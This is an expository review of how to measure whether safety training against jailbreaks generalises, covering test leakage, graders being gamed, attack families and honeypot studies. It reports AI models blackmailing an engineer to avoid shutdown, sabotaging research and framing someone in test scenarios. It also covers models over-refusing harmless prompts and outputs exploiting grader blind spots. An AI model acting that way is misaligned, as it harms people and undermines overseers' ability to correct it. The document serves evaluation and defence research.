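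A simpler result in the same paper is more useful for small suites. If developers have received only $k$ bits of information from a test, reuse can multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most $2^k$. Suppose a suite has a 0.1% chance of giving a badly wrong result for any given model fixed in advance. After five answers of "pass" or "fail", the chance for the next model is at most 32 × 0.1% = 3.2%. This supports Google's practice of giving developers only general findings, because a detailed report after every run would quickly make the bound too weak to be useful.

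### Leakage and how to check for it

Even a test that developers run only once proves little if its prompts have leaked into training. If a share $c$ of the test prompts are copies of training prompts and the model now refuses all the copies, the measured attack success rate is $(1-c)$ times the true rate on new prompts. With 40% copies, the test would measure a true rate of 10% as 6%.

Near-duplicates are the most obvious way for test prompts to leak into training. They often arise when a team writes variants of each attack, mixes them together and holds out a random tenth. With 20 families of 50 variants each, almost every family ends up on both sides of the split. Searching for identical text misses paraphrases and translations, so it helps to compare prompts by meaning as well, using embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together). Attack templates and harmful requests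 should be compared separately, because either can leak without the other. It is safer to assign whole families to one side before anyone writes the variants. Testers can also report results separately for prompts with and without a close match in training. A much lower attack success rate on the matched prompts is a warning sign that leakage has skewed the results.

Shared sources are harder to detect because no prompt has to appear twice. Training and test prompts might share a style because they come from the same website, contractors or attack-writing model. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark that resembles Chatbot Arena's conversations. When the share of Arena data in the mixture rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A later section describes an Anthropic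 experiment that varied how closely safety training resembled the company's own test. To check for this kind of leakage, developers need a record of each prompt's source. They can then hold out an entire source and compare the model's results on familiar and unfamiliar sources, before and after training.

A second public benchmark may be a familiar source. Kaur compared two public suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries, and Kaur concludes that the two suites partly overlap. The evidence for overlap is mixed, because by other measures the suites were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Still, passing both is probably weaker evidence than passing the two independent tests in the calculation that gave 90%.

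Once a benchmark is published, its prompts and discussions of how models answered them get into the web pages that developers collect for pretraining. Companies can also train on the prompts directly. Developers can search their training data for the benchmark's text, but outsiders usually can't. An outsider can instead write new prompts to the same specification, confirm on models that predate the benchmark that the old and new prompts are equally hard, and then run both sets on the current model. If the current model does much better on the published prompts, they have probably leaked into its training data. Keeping a benchmark private avoids this problem as long as the prompts stay secret, but a developer can record them when its model is tested through its own servers.

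## Experiments that train on some attacks and test on others

Only experiments can show whether refusals learned on one set of attacks carry over to another. Researchers train a model, usually a small open-weight one, on some attacks and test it on attacks that differ in a known way. Most of these experiments change only the request or the wording, which are among the easier of the five levels of separation, and few hold out a whole attack family.

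Many of the experiments also use supervised training (teaching the model to reproduce example answers prepared beforehand) rather than reinforcement learning. A result from one kind of training may not hold for the other.

### New prompts from a familiar source

Several studies use WildJailbreak, a large public collection of prompts with separate training and evaluation sets. It includes plain harmful requests, jailbreaks that language models wrote, and harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

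The Qwen team used both sets in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3Guard is a family of models that classify prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. To show that Qwen3Guard could act as a grader in reinforcement learning, the team used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without written-out reasoning. They sampled eight answers to each harmful training prompt and dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all were unsafe, since the model would have learned nothing from it. This left about 13,700 training samples with reasoning and 6,700 without.

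The team tried two rewards. The safety-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard classified both the reasoning and the answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score $h$ from another model:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the hybrid reward, a refusal cannot score above −5, even if the request is harmful. The model scores highest by giving a safe answer that is still somewhat useful, such as a harmless version of what the user wanted.

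The team then tested the model on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Two graders marked the answers for safety: the much larger Qwen3-235B, and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group. These are the results without written-out reasoning:

| Training | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
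| Safety-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The model can't have improved this much on new prompts just by memorizing individual training prompts. But the test jailbreaks came from the same source as the training ones, so the model may still have learned to recognize the style of WildJailbreak's attacks. The test was harder than the training in one respect, because the team filtered out training attacks that beat the model eight times out of eight but did not filter the test set this way.

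The safety-only model scored nearly perfectly by refusing almost everything. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, because only 2,000 were harmful. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in models that refuse any prompt with risky vocabulary.

### Why the reward grader shouldn't mark the test

The Qwen team did not use Qwen3Guard to score the test, to avoid what it calls a "metric hack". An answer can earn a high reward because it is safe or because the grader misclassifies it as safe, and training reinforces both kinds of answer. If the same grader then scores the test, it will misclassify the same harmful answers.

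Suppose that before training, 40% of a model's answers to attacks are harmful and the grader catches 90% of them, so the measured attack success rate is 36%. After training, 20% are harmful, but most are now of a kind the grader misses, so it catches only 10% of them and the measured rate is 2%. A second grader that still catches 90% would measure 18%.

The measured improvement also depends on the test grader. On the same answers from the hybrid-trained model, Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe and WildGuard 1.9%. Compared with the untrained model, unsafe answers fell by 74% according to Qwen3-235B and by 95% according to WildGuard. Training clearly helped, but a developer who used only WildGuard would conclude that the problem was almost solved. Without human labels for these answers, there is no way to tell which grader is more accurate. The two agreed closely only on the safety-only model,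 whose refusals are easy to grade.

A test grader isn't always independent of the reward grader, even when they are different models. Several Qwen models, including a version of Qwen3-235B, labeled training data for Qwen3Guard, so the reward grader and one of the test graders may share blind spots. Even so, Qwen3-235B was the stricter of the two test graders. If a developer can add only one extra check, having people label a sample of the trained model's answers is probably better than adding another classifier from the same family.

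That sample needs to contain some harmful answers, as a validation in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. *SAVeR²* used GPT-4o for grading in training and a classifier called Llama Guard to grade the test, then compared Llama Guard's verdicts with human labels. The two agreed on 89.3% of the untrained model's answers and 99.0% of the trained model's. But the human labelers found no harmful answers in the trained model's sample, so a classifier that called everything safe would have scored 100%. The comparison therefore shows that Llama Guard rarely raises a false alarm on the trained model's answers, but not how many harmful answers it would miss.

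### What a perfect score leaves open

The method in that November 2026 paper is supervised training on 100 examples, followed by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scores whether the model's reasoning identifies the risk, whether the reasoning and answer avoid harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. Qwen3-4B-Thinking resisted 84% of WildJailbreak attacks before this training and 100% after it.

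Successful attacks fell from 40 to zero on the test's 250 prompts. Even if the prompts are independent draws, the true success rate on similar attacks could be as high as 1.2%.

It is also unclear how much the test prompts differed from the training prompts. Sun and colleagues took their harmful training prompts from three other collections, JailBreakHub, ALERT and WildGuardMix, which in principle separates training from testing better than splitting WildJailbreak would. But several of the same researchers built WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so the two may share a style or even some prompts. A search for near-duplicates would help settle this.

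WildJailbreak no longer separates good methods from ordinary ones very well. Sun and colleagues also trained three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate it. Those trained using GRPO with a single safety score resisted 93.2% to 99.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks, and those trained with the full method resisted 98.0% to 100%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat the full method by 99.2% to 98.4%, a difference of two prompts. On AdvBench requests, three automated attack methods still succeeded against the paper's trained model 2% to 4% of the time.

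Qwen3-4B-Thinking's maths result barely changed, but no rate of false refusals is reported for it. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the same method raised the average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts from 5% to 48%. Adding harmless prompts to the training lowered it to 22%. Some of the resistance behind Qwen3-4B-Thinking's perfect score may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

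Sun and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader. Qwen2.5-7B resisted only 60% of the WildJailbreak attacks, but the model trained on its grades resisted 97%. They conclude that the model learned to reason about safety rather than just copying its grader. This is plausible, since recognising a harmful answer is easier than resisting a clever request for one. But a model that had only become quicker to refuse would also outscore its grader, and the test used only harmful prompts, so it couldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless ones too.

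Finally, the score applies only to the tested model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same training recipe and finds that the resulting models are vulnerable to different jailbreaks. A developer who retrains with the same recipe should therefore test the new model too.

### New requests in the same attack format

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower and cleaner split, with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in the training set and another 100 in the test set. Every jailbreak wrapped its request in a role play or invented scenario, so the test used new requests but the same family of jailbreaks.

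The method is a close relative of reinforcement learning that needs no grader. It uses two copies of the same model. A frozen copy sees the harmful request in its plain form, which it normally refuses. The copy in training sees the jailbreak and writes an answer $y$. For each token (a word or part of a word), the software calculates

$$\delta_t=\log \pi_{\text{trained}}(y_t\mid \text{jailbreak},\,y_{<t})-\log \pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t\mid \text{plain request},\,y_{<t})$$

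where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. A large positive $\delta_t$ means that the token is much more likely after the jailbreak than after the plain request, as the first words of a harmful answer would be. Training makes such tokens less likely, until the model responds to the jailbreak much as it would to the plain request.

Han and colleagues compared this with a supervised version, in which the model learns to answer each jailbreak by reproducing its own stored refusal of the plain request. They tested both versions on the fixed jailbreaks, then against an attacking model trained separately against each defended model. The attacker had up to 40 tries per request. The table gives attack success rates.

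| Model | Test | Untrained | Supervised | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed prompts | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Trained attacker | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed prompts | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0% |
| | Trained attacker | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed prompts | 36.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| | Trained attacker | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The two methods scored too closely on the fixed prompts to tell apart with about 100 requests. The attacker then found weaknesses in both supervised Qwen models that the fixed prompts had mostly missed. The supervised Qwen3-4B model had a perfect score on the fixed prompts but failed on one request in six when tested with the attacker.

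The supervised gpt-oss-20b has zeros in both rows because the training badly damaged the model. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, while the on-policy version scored 88.4%. But on-policy training did lower Qwen3-8B's accuracy, from 57.1% to 37.9% on a set of hard science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% on MATH-500.

The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It checked whether each answer was a refusal and, if not, rated how convincing ($c$) and how specific ($s$) it was, from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if

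$$\frac{c+s-2}{8}\ge 0.75$$

which requires the two ratings to add up to at least 8. Neither defence learned from this grader's scores, so neither had a chance to exploit its blind spots. The attacker did learn from them, and may have found some answers that the grader wrongly rated as harmful, which would make the success rates too high. There is also an error in the other direction. The grader read only the first 400 words of each answer, and a long answer can turn harmful after that.

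The test attacks were also weaker than the training attacks before the model was trained. Han and colleagues kept generating jailbreaks until more than 90% of the training requests had one that worked on the untrained model. The fixed jailbreaks used on the test requests worked only 32% to 38% of the time. A near-zero success rate after training is therefore less impressive on the test set than it would be on the training set.

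### Unseen variants and unseen families

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested the next level of separation, variants of a known attack, in an older study called *Rapid Response*. They asked how quickly a developer could block a jailbreak after seeing it used. They left the chatbot unchanged and used supervised training on an input classifier, a separate model that reads each prompt and blocks or allows it.

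Peng and colleagues chose six families of attack, including role play, encoding and long conversations that escalate gradually. They gave the defence one successful example from each family, and another language model wrote roughly 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests. They trained the classifier on these imitations and on ordinary user queries, then tested it on new requests using both the same six attacks and altered versions of them. For example, the altered encoding attack used a code that was not in the training data.

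On the original attacks, the success rate fell by an average of 99.6%, or more than 240-fold. On slightly altered versions, it fell by 93.6%, or more than 15-fold. Both are large improvements, but the altered attacks kept 6.4% of their starting success rate, about sixteen times the 0.4% that the original attacks kept.

The same study tried filters that search for fixed patterns of text. With one example per family, these filters cut success on known attacks more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the trained classifier did. Two defences that look strong on known attacks can therefore differ widely on variants. Without the imitations, the classifier let through 12% of attacks across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full number.

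Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that it refused ordinary queries no more often than the original system, which means extra caution can't explain most of the gain. But the harmless queries in training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat, so the refusal rate might be higher on other harmless prompts. The experiment also provides little evidence about how well the classifier would handle a seventh family of attacks, because it was trained on examples of all six.

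These rates don't transfer directly to safety reinforcement learning, because a classifier only has to sort prompts, while a chatbot has to learn to refuse without losing its other abilities. But the advice about variety seems likely to transfer. A developer who turns each new jailbreak into many varied training prompts should get broader refusals than one who trains only on the original wording.

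Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested the supervised consistency method on a much larger chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built jailbreaks from HarmBench requests and kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This gave between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. They tested on requests from two other benchmarks, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, using some jailbreaks that had appeared in training and some that hadn't. On ClearHarm, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

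The requests came from a new source, which is better than splitting HarmBench. But an average over familiar and unfamiliar attacks can hide a model's weakness against the unfamiliar ones. If half the attacks were new and the model resisted every familiar one, the success rate on the new attacks would be 5.8%. If only a tenth were new, it could be 29%. The testers know which jailbreaks they trained on, so they could easily report the two groups separately.

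The training also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Averaged over two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, the trained Gemini model answered 75.5%. Another version of the method trains the model to have similar internal activity on the plain and disguised requests. That model answered 88.3%, and Irpan and colleagues found that this version had almost no effect on false refusals. But attacks succeeded against it 38.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the supervised version. The sets of harmless prompts were small (86 and 105), so the 75.5% has a margin of error of about nine points. The grader was a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it shared an origin with the model under test, though the training didn't use its scores.

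A 2026 study of incomplete prompts found that tuning a model on some categories made it more vulnerable to most of the unseen ones. An average can hide this. Suppose attacks start with a 40% success rate in each of ten equally large categories, and training reduces it to zero in three but raises it to 50% in the other seven. The overall rate falls to 35%, even though most categories got worse. *SafeEvolve*, which used reinforcement learning, found a similar result with planted backdoors, so the danger isn't limited to supervised training.

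### Surface shortcuts in refusal training

Refusal training rewards a model for refusing the harmful prompts in its training set, and the model can often find an easier way to do that than judging whether each request is harmful. If most of those prompts mention weapons or start with the same kind of role play, the model can refuse any prompt with those features. This shortcut works on in-distribution tests, but it fails on attacks without the features and makes the model refuse harmless prompts that have them.

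*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) attributes the failures of refusal training on new attacks to shortcuts of this kind. When the researchers sampled many answers to each attack instead of one, the model often refused in at least one of them. This suggests that the model already had the knowledge to recognise the request as harmful, but training hadn't taught it to use that knowledge reliably.

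This distinction matters because reinforcement learning builds on refusals that already occur sometimes. If a model refuses an unseen attack one time in ten, a group of eight answers contains at least one refusal with probability $1-0.9^8\approx 57\%$. But the sampling test is lenient. With 16 answers, the same model would produce at least one refusal 81% of the time, even though 90% of its answers would be harmful. A model that refused at random would also do well, so the test needs matched harmless prompts to show that the occasional refusals respond to harmful content.

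Another proposed shortcut is for training to change only the first few words of an answer, leaving the model able to continue harmfully. Irpan and colleagues discuss this hypothesis of "shallow" safety alignment, under which a jailbreak becomes much easier once it gets the model past those words without a refusal. Sun and colleagues checked for this by comparing the next-token probabilities of their trained and untrained models at each position in an answer. On harmful prompts, the difference stayed large well beyond the opening. This is evidence against the shallowest kind of change, but even if training changes the whole answer, the model's refusals could still depend on surface features.

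A partial remedy is to choose training prompts on which the shortcut fails. For Qwen3Guard's training data, the Qwen team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so the classifier couldn't rely on the shared phrasing. The same idea applies to reinforcement learning if training rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts in attack-like wrappers.

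In Sun and colleagues' experiment, adding harmless prompts from a collection called FalseReject reduced false refusals more on a different collection, XSTest (from 42% to 10%), than on FalseReject's own test prompts (from 65% to 39%). FalseReject's prompts were evidently harder from the start, which may explain why the improvement was smaller on the familiar source.

### Supervised training compared with reinforcement learning

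*Beyond SFT* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering. Reinforcement learning improved safety more, and more consistently across models, while doing less damage to reasoning ability. A likely explanation is that supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards answers it wouldn't have written itself, while reinforcement learning adjusts the answers it already gives.

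Han and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since both of their methods started from the same model and the same 100 requests. But for Qwen3-4B, the on-policy version went through the prompts 18 times and generated eight new answers to each prompt every time, for a total of 144 per prompt, while the supervised version went through them five times with a single stored answer per prompt. Some of the on-policy advantage could therefore come from training on more varied answers. The study also didn't include reinforcement learning with a safety grader, so it shows at most that training a model on its own answers helps.

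Sun and colleagues' comparison covers more methods but is less controlled, because different teams prepared the training data. All the methods below start from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.8% | 5% |
| SafeChain | Supervised | 41.2% | 2% |
| R1-Act | Supervised | 30.4% | 49% |
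| STAR-1 | Supervised | 10.4% | 35% |
| RealSafe-R1 | Supervised | 1.8% | 65% |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts | Mostly reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 48% |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | Mostly reinforcement learning | 4.4% | 22% |

The best supervised method, RealSafe-R1, does as well as reinforcement learning on attack success, but it refuses about two-thirds of the harmless prompts (last column). Adding harmless prompts to SAVeR²'s training cut its false refusals by more than half, though about seven more attacks out of 250 succeeded. Most developers would probably accept that trade for an ordinary chatbot. We can't tell from the table whether RealSafe-R1 would have improved as much with the same harmless prompts, so part of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning may come from the data.

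In practice, developers combine the methods. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) is an early and influential example. OpenAI used supervised training to teach its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and how to consult them while reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the policies. In an out-of-distribution test, OpenAI left encoded and non-English jailbreaks out of the safety training and found that the models still resisted them. The mismatched generalisation hypothesis predicts failure on these formats, so the result is more informative than one from splitting a single benchmark into training and test sets. It doesn't show which of the two training stages was responsible. The models are also old now, and attackers have had two years to find formats that nobody tested.

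On the whole, the evidence favours reinforcement learning, or at least training on the model's own answers, but the advantage is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. Lessons about testing can be applied from one method to the other more safely than success rates can. Both kinds of training can produce a model that does very well against familiar attacks or refuses too much, and the same checks reveal these problems in either case.

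### Measuring the distance from training to test

All these studies sort test prompts into a few groups, such as "same source" or "unseen variant". *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) replaces the groups with a continuous measure, the distance between a test prompt and the training prompts. For supervised training, Wang picked 47 WildJailbreak prompts that have many close neighbours in the collection. The test uses another 2,999 prompts from the collection, at varied distances from those 47.

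Wang computes distance by converting each prompt into an embedding from the model itself and reducing the number of dimensions. The experiment covers three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. A fourth model, OLMo-3.1-32B, judges the answers.

This design is useful because it produces a curve of refusals against distance. As with attack families, the baseline at each distance is the untrained model's refusal rate. If training taught the model only to recognise the 47 prompts and their near-copies, refusals should rise sharply at short distances and hardly at all further out. If it taught a general rule, they should rise by a similar proportion at every distance. If the curve slopes down gradually, it would show how far a developer can trust the training and where to add more examples. Splitting 2,999 prompts into ten equal groups by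 distance gives about 300 per group, enough to estimate each group's refusal rate to within about six percentage points.

A prompt may be far away in an embedding because it asks for something different, uses a different attack, or is much longer, and these call for different fixes. Computing one distance for the request and another for the wrapper would help to distinguish these causes. Plotting harmless prompts on the same scale would also help, since a model that had started refusing everything would have a flat curve.

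The design does not depend on supervised training. A team running safety reinforcement learning could measure the distance from each test prompt to its nearest training prompt and draw the same curve. The team would still need test prompts from outside the training source, because even the most distant of Wang's 2,999 prompts comes from WildJailbreak.

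## Experiments that vary how closely training resembles the test

Wang's experiment keeps the training prompts fixed and varies how much the test prompts differ from them. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have instead kept their tests fixed and varied the training, from close imitations of a test to material that has almost nothing in common with it.

Most of this work concerns wider misbehaviour, such as blackmail, deception and cheating on coding tasks, as well as jailbreaks. Its lessons about training and testing apply to jailbreak testing, but its success rates don't, because a jailbreak involves an attacker searching for a prompt that works, and most of these tests have none. A developer can train on imitations of a jailbreak suite just as easily as on imitations of a blackmail test, and in both cases the score can improve without the model becoming safer elsewhere.

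### Imitations of a blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models from several companies as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some of them, including Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this. Its main measure is the average rate of misbehavior across three honeypots, test scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

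The team began by training almost directly on the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas structured like those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model turned down the temptation, and used these for supervised training. Even so, the rate fell only to 15%.

They then improved the answers by generating them with extra instructions about ethics in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

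The most efficient dataset looked quite different. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model only gives advice, in an ordinary chat.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, answers that discuss ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
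| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Models trained on the last two datasets did equally well on the honeypots but differed on a broader automated audit that the team had kept separate from training. Training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score of those compared.

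The datasets differed in how the team produced the answers, as well as in how closely they resembled the test. For the advice set, Claude rewrote every answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the honeypot rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Some of the 28-fold reduction in data may therefore come from better answers rather than from the data being less like the test.

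The advice set is also closer to the honeypots than it looks, because it changes the setting and the model's role but keeps the theme of breaking rules to reach a goal. The team compared many variants by their honeypot scores, so a difference of a point or two between datasets could be luck, but the difference between 19% and 1% is too large for that.

### How a test loses its power to detect

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general. Three fictional scenarios are a useful test only if a model's behaviour in them reflects its behaviour elsewhere. Training on imitations of those scenarios can change how the model behaves in them without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

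Suppose a developer runs a honeypot 20 times. If the model misbehaves in 22% of runs, the chance of seeing misbehavior at least once is $1-0.78^{20}$, or 99%. If training on imitations then lowers the rate to 1%, the chance falls to $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%. A model that is just as dangerous in other settings will now usually pass. In the earlier Bayes calculation, this moves the likelihood ratio of a pass towards one.

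Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be a real case of training that improved behavior on a test without generalizing well. It and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on imitations of the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model in situations very different from that training. The comparison isn't controlled, because Anthropic changed many other parts of its safety training between these models.

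The same researchers think it sensible to train directly on narrow problems, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak, because the developer wants to fix that one weakness and isn't using it as a sign of anything else. But once imitations of an attack are in the training data, resisting it shows only that the fix worked, so the attack can no longer represent jailbreaks in general in the final suite. The suite then needs an attack from another family in its place.

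This could happen even if none of the 10,000 transcripts was a copy of a honeypot. Developers should therefore record which tests inspired each training set, as well as check for copied text.

### Safety training in chat and behaviour in agent tasks

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the blackmail. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of its safety data was chats without tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat. The researchers think that in the honeypots, where the model acts through tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. As evidence, they report that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

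As a remedy, the researchers changed the prompts used for reinforcement learning on harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. They kept the user messages the same but added tool descriptions and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Some of the new system prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. The new prompts were still quite unlike the honeypots, because the tools were useless for the request and the model was still talking to a human user. Mixing these prompts into training made the model improve faster on the honeypots.

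In the opening summary, this training "substantially reduced" the misbehaviour, but in the detailed account the improvement is described as small but significant. The team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so their separate effects are unknown. The team also measured the honeypot score rather than the attack success rate, so it is unclear whether the model also refused jailbreaks more reliably in agent tasks.

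Still, the change takes little work, since a developer can reuse jailbreak prompts it already has. Testers can do the same with a final suite by running each attack once as a plain chat and once with tools available. Reporting the two rates separately would show whether refusals learned in chat carry over to a new setting, which is the last of the five levels of separation.

### Rewarding good behaviour in one domain and testing it in another

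Anthropic compared datasets mostly through supervised training, but reports similar effects when it used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning for their main experiment. They generated realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation tests one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and comes with its own grading criteria.

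The team trained one model on 5% trait data and 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data. They trained a second model from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing power, on ordinary data only. On new conversations from the same source as the trait data, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the ordinary one 0.406. The team also compared the models on 53 public and internal tests, all built independently of the trait data, covering deception, cheating, harmful agent tasks, health advice and more. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average difference across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

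The trait-trained model did better on 44 of the 53 tests, but only 30 of those gains were statistically significant. It did no better on the other nine, and on three of those it was significantly worse. That leaves 20 tests with no significant difference between the two models. The result is strong overall, but weaker than "44 of 53" suggests.

Two further runs tested whether the gains extend to subjects missing from the trait data. In one, the researchers removed all health and science conversations from the trait data, and the model still made similar gains on health and mental-health tests. In the other, they used only health conversations, and the model beat the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests in other subjects. On coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for behaving honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its improvement on a general misalignment test, from 0.840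 to 0.877, was not significant.

The reward mattered more than the prompts. The model improved on seven of ten representative tests when the team rewarded the trait, but did not improve significantly on any of them when the team used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness. Few of the jailbreak experiments in the previous section include a control like this. Researchers would need to train on the same attack prompts, reward something other than safety, and check that the attack success rate does not change.

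The study's closest thing to a jailbreak is a persona test, in which the researchers put a description of a harmful character before the prompt and measured how far the model's score fell on five health and mental-health tests.

| Persona | Ordinary model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives disallowed mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
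| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The trait-trained model's score fell much less than the other model's under both harmful personas. The helpful persona raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trained model had not just stopped following personas. But the researchers tried only two harmful personas and didn't adapt them to the trained model the way a real attacker would.

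More frequent refusals explain part of the gains. On the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of prompts, up from 13.2%, and in everyday chats it refused 2.7%, up from 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models on prompts that neither refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But seven of those 20 tests use conversations from the same source as the training data, and the average gain on the other 13 is only about 0.06. Refusals probably account for most of the improvement on the test for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, because the score barely changed on prompts that neither model refused, from 0.549 to 0.551.

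The researchers also acknowledge that the tests may be closer to the training than they look, because a test of cheating in code and a conversation about truthfulness may both depend on a general tendency to be honest. This is part of their hypothesis, but it also means that testers can't assume a test is independent just because its subject matter differs from the training. Evaluation awareness could also explain the gains, which were smaller on the 16 tests built from real user traffic, averaging 3.6 points.

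### How far documents about good behaviour reach

Both companies have also trained models on documents about how AIs behave, which are further from any test. In Anthropic's experiments, training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

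OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found much less. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs choose a good action over a bad one. They trained the second on documents in which the AIs choose the bad action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

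The tests form a rough scale of distance from the documents.

| Test | Effect of good documents compared with bad ones |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used to write the documents | Clearly better answers |
| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | Better answers, by a smaller margin |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, better on one, worse on one |
| Agent tests | No significant difference on average |

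This pattern is expected when training has mostly taught the model how to answer one kind of question. If the researchers had run only the multiple-choice tests, they would have reported a success.

The copy trained on bad documents was a valuable control. On the chat tests, both kinds of documents gave scores at least as high as no documents. Without that copy, the researchers could easily have credited the gains to the good examples. They suggest instead that training on either kind of document made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model. Anthropic compared its model with one that had seen no such documents, so that comparison doesn't rule out the same explanation.

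The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's good documents beat the bad ones on only one chat test, a blackmail scenario, which is the same kind of test that Anthropic used. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for Claude's values and described its character, while OpenAI's mostly showed an AI making a choice. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and Anthropic found that documents and later safety training worked well together.

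### Incidental patterns in training data

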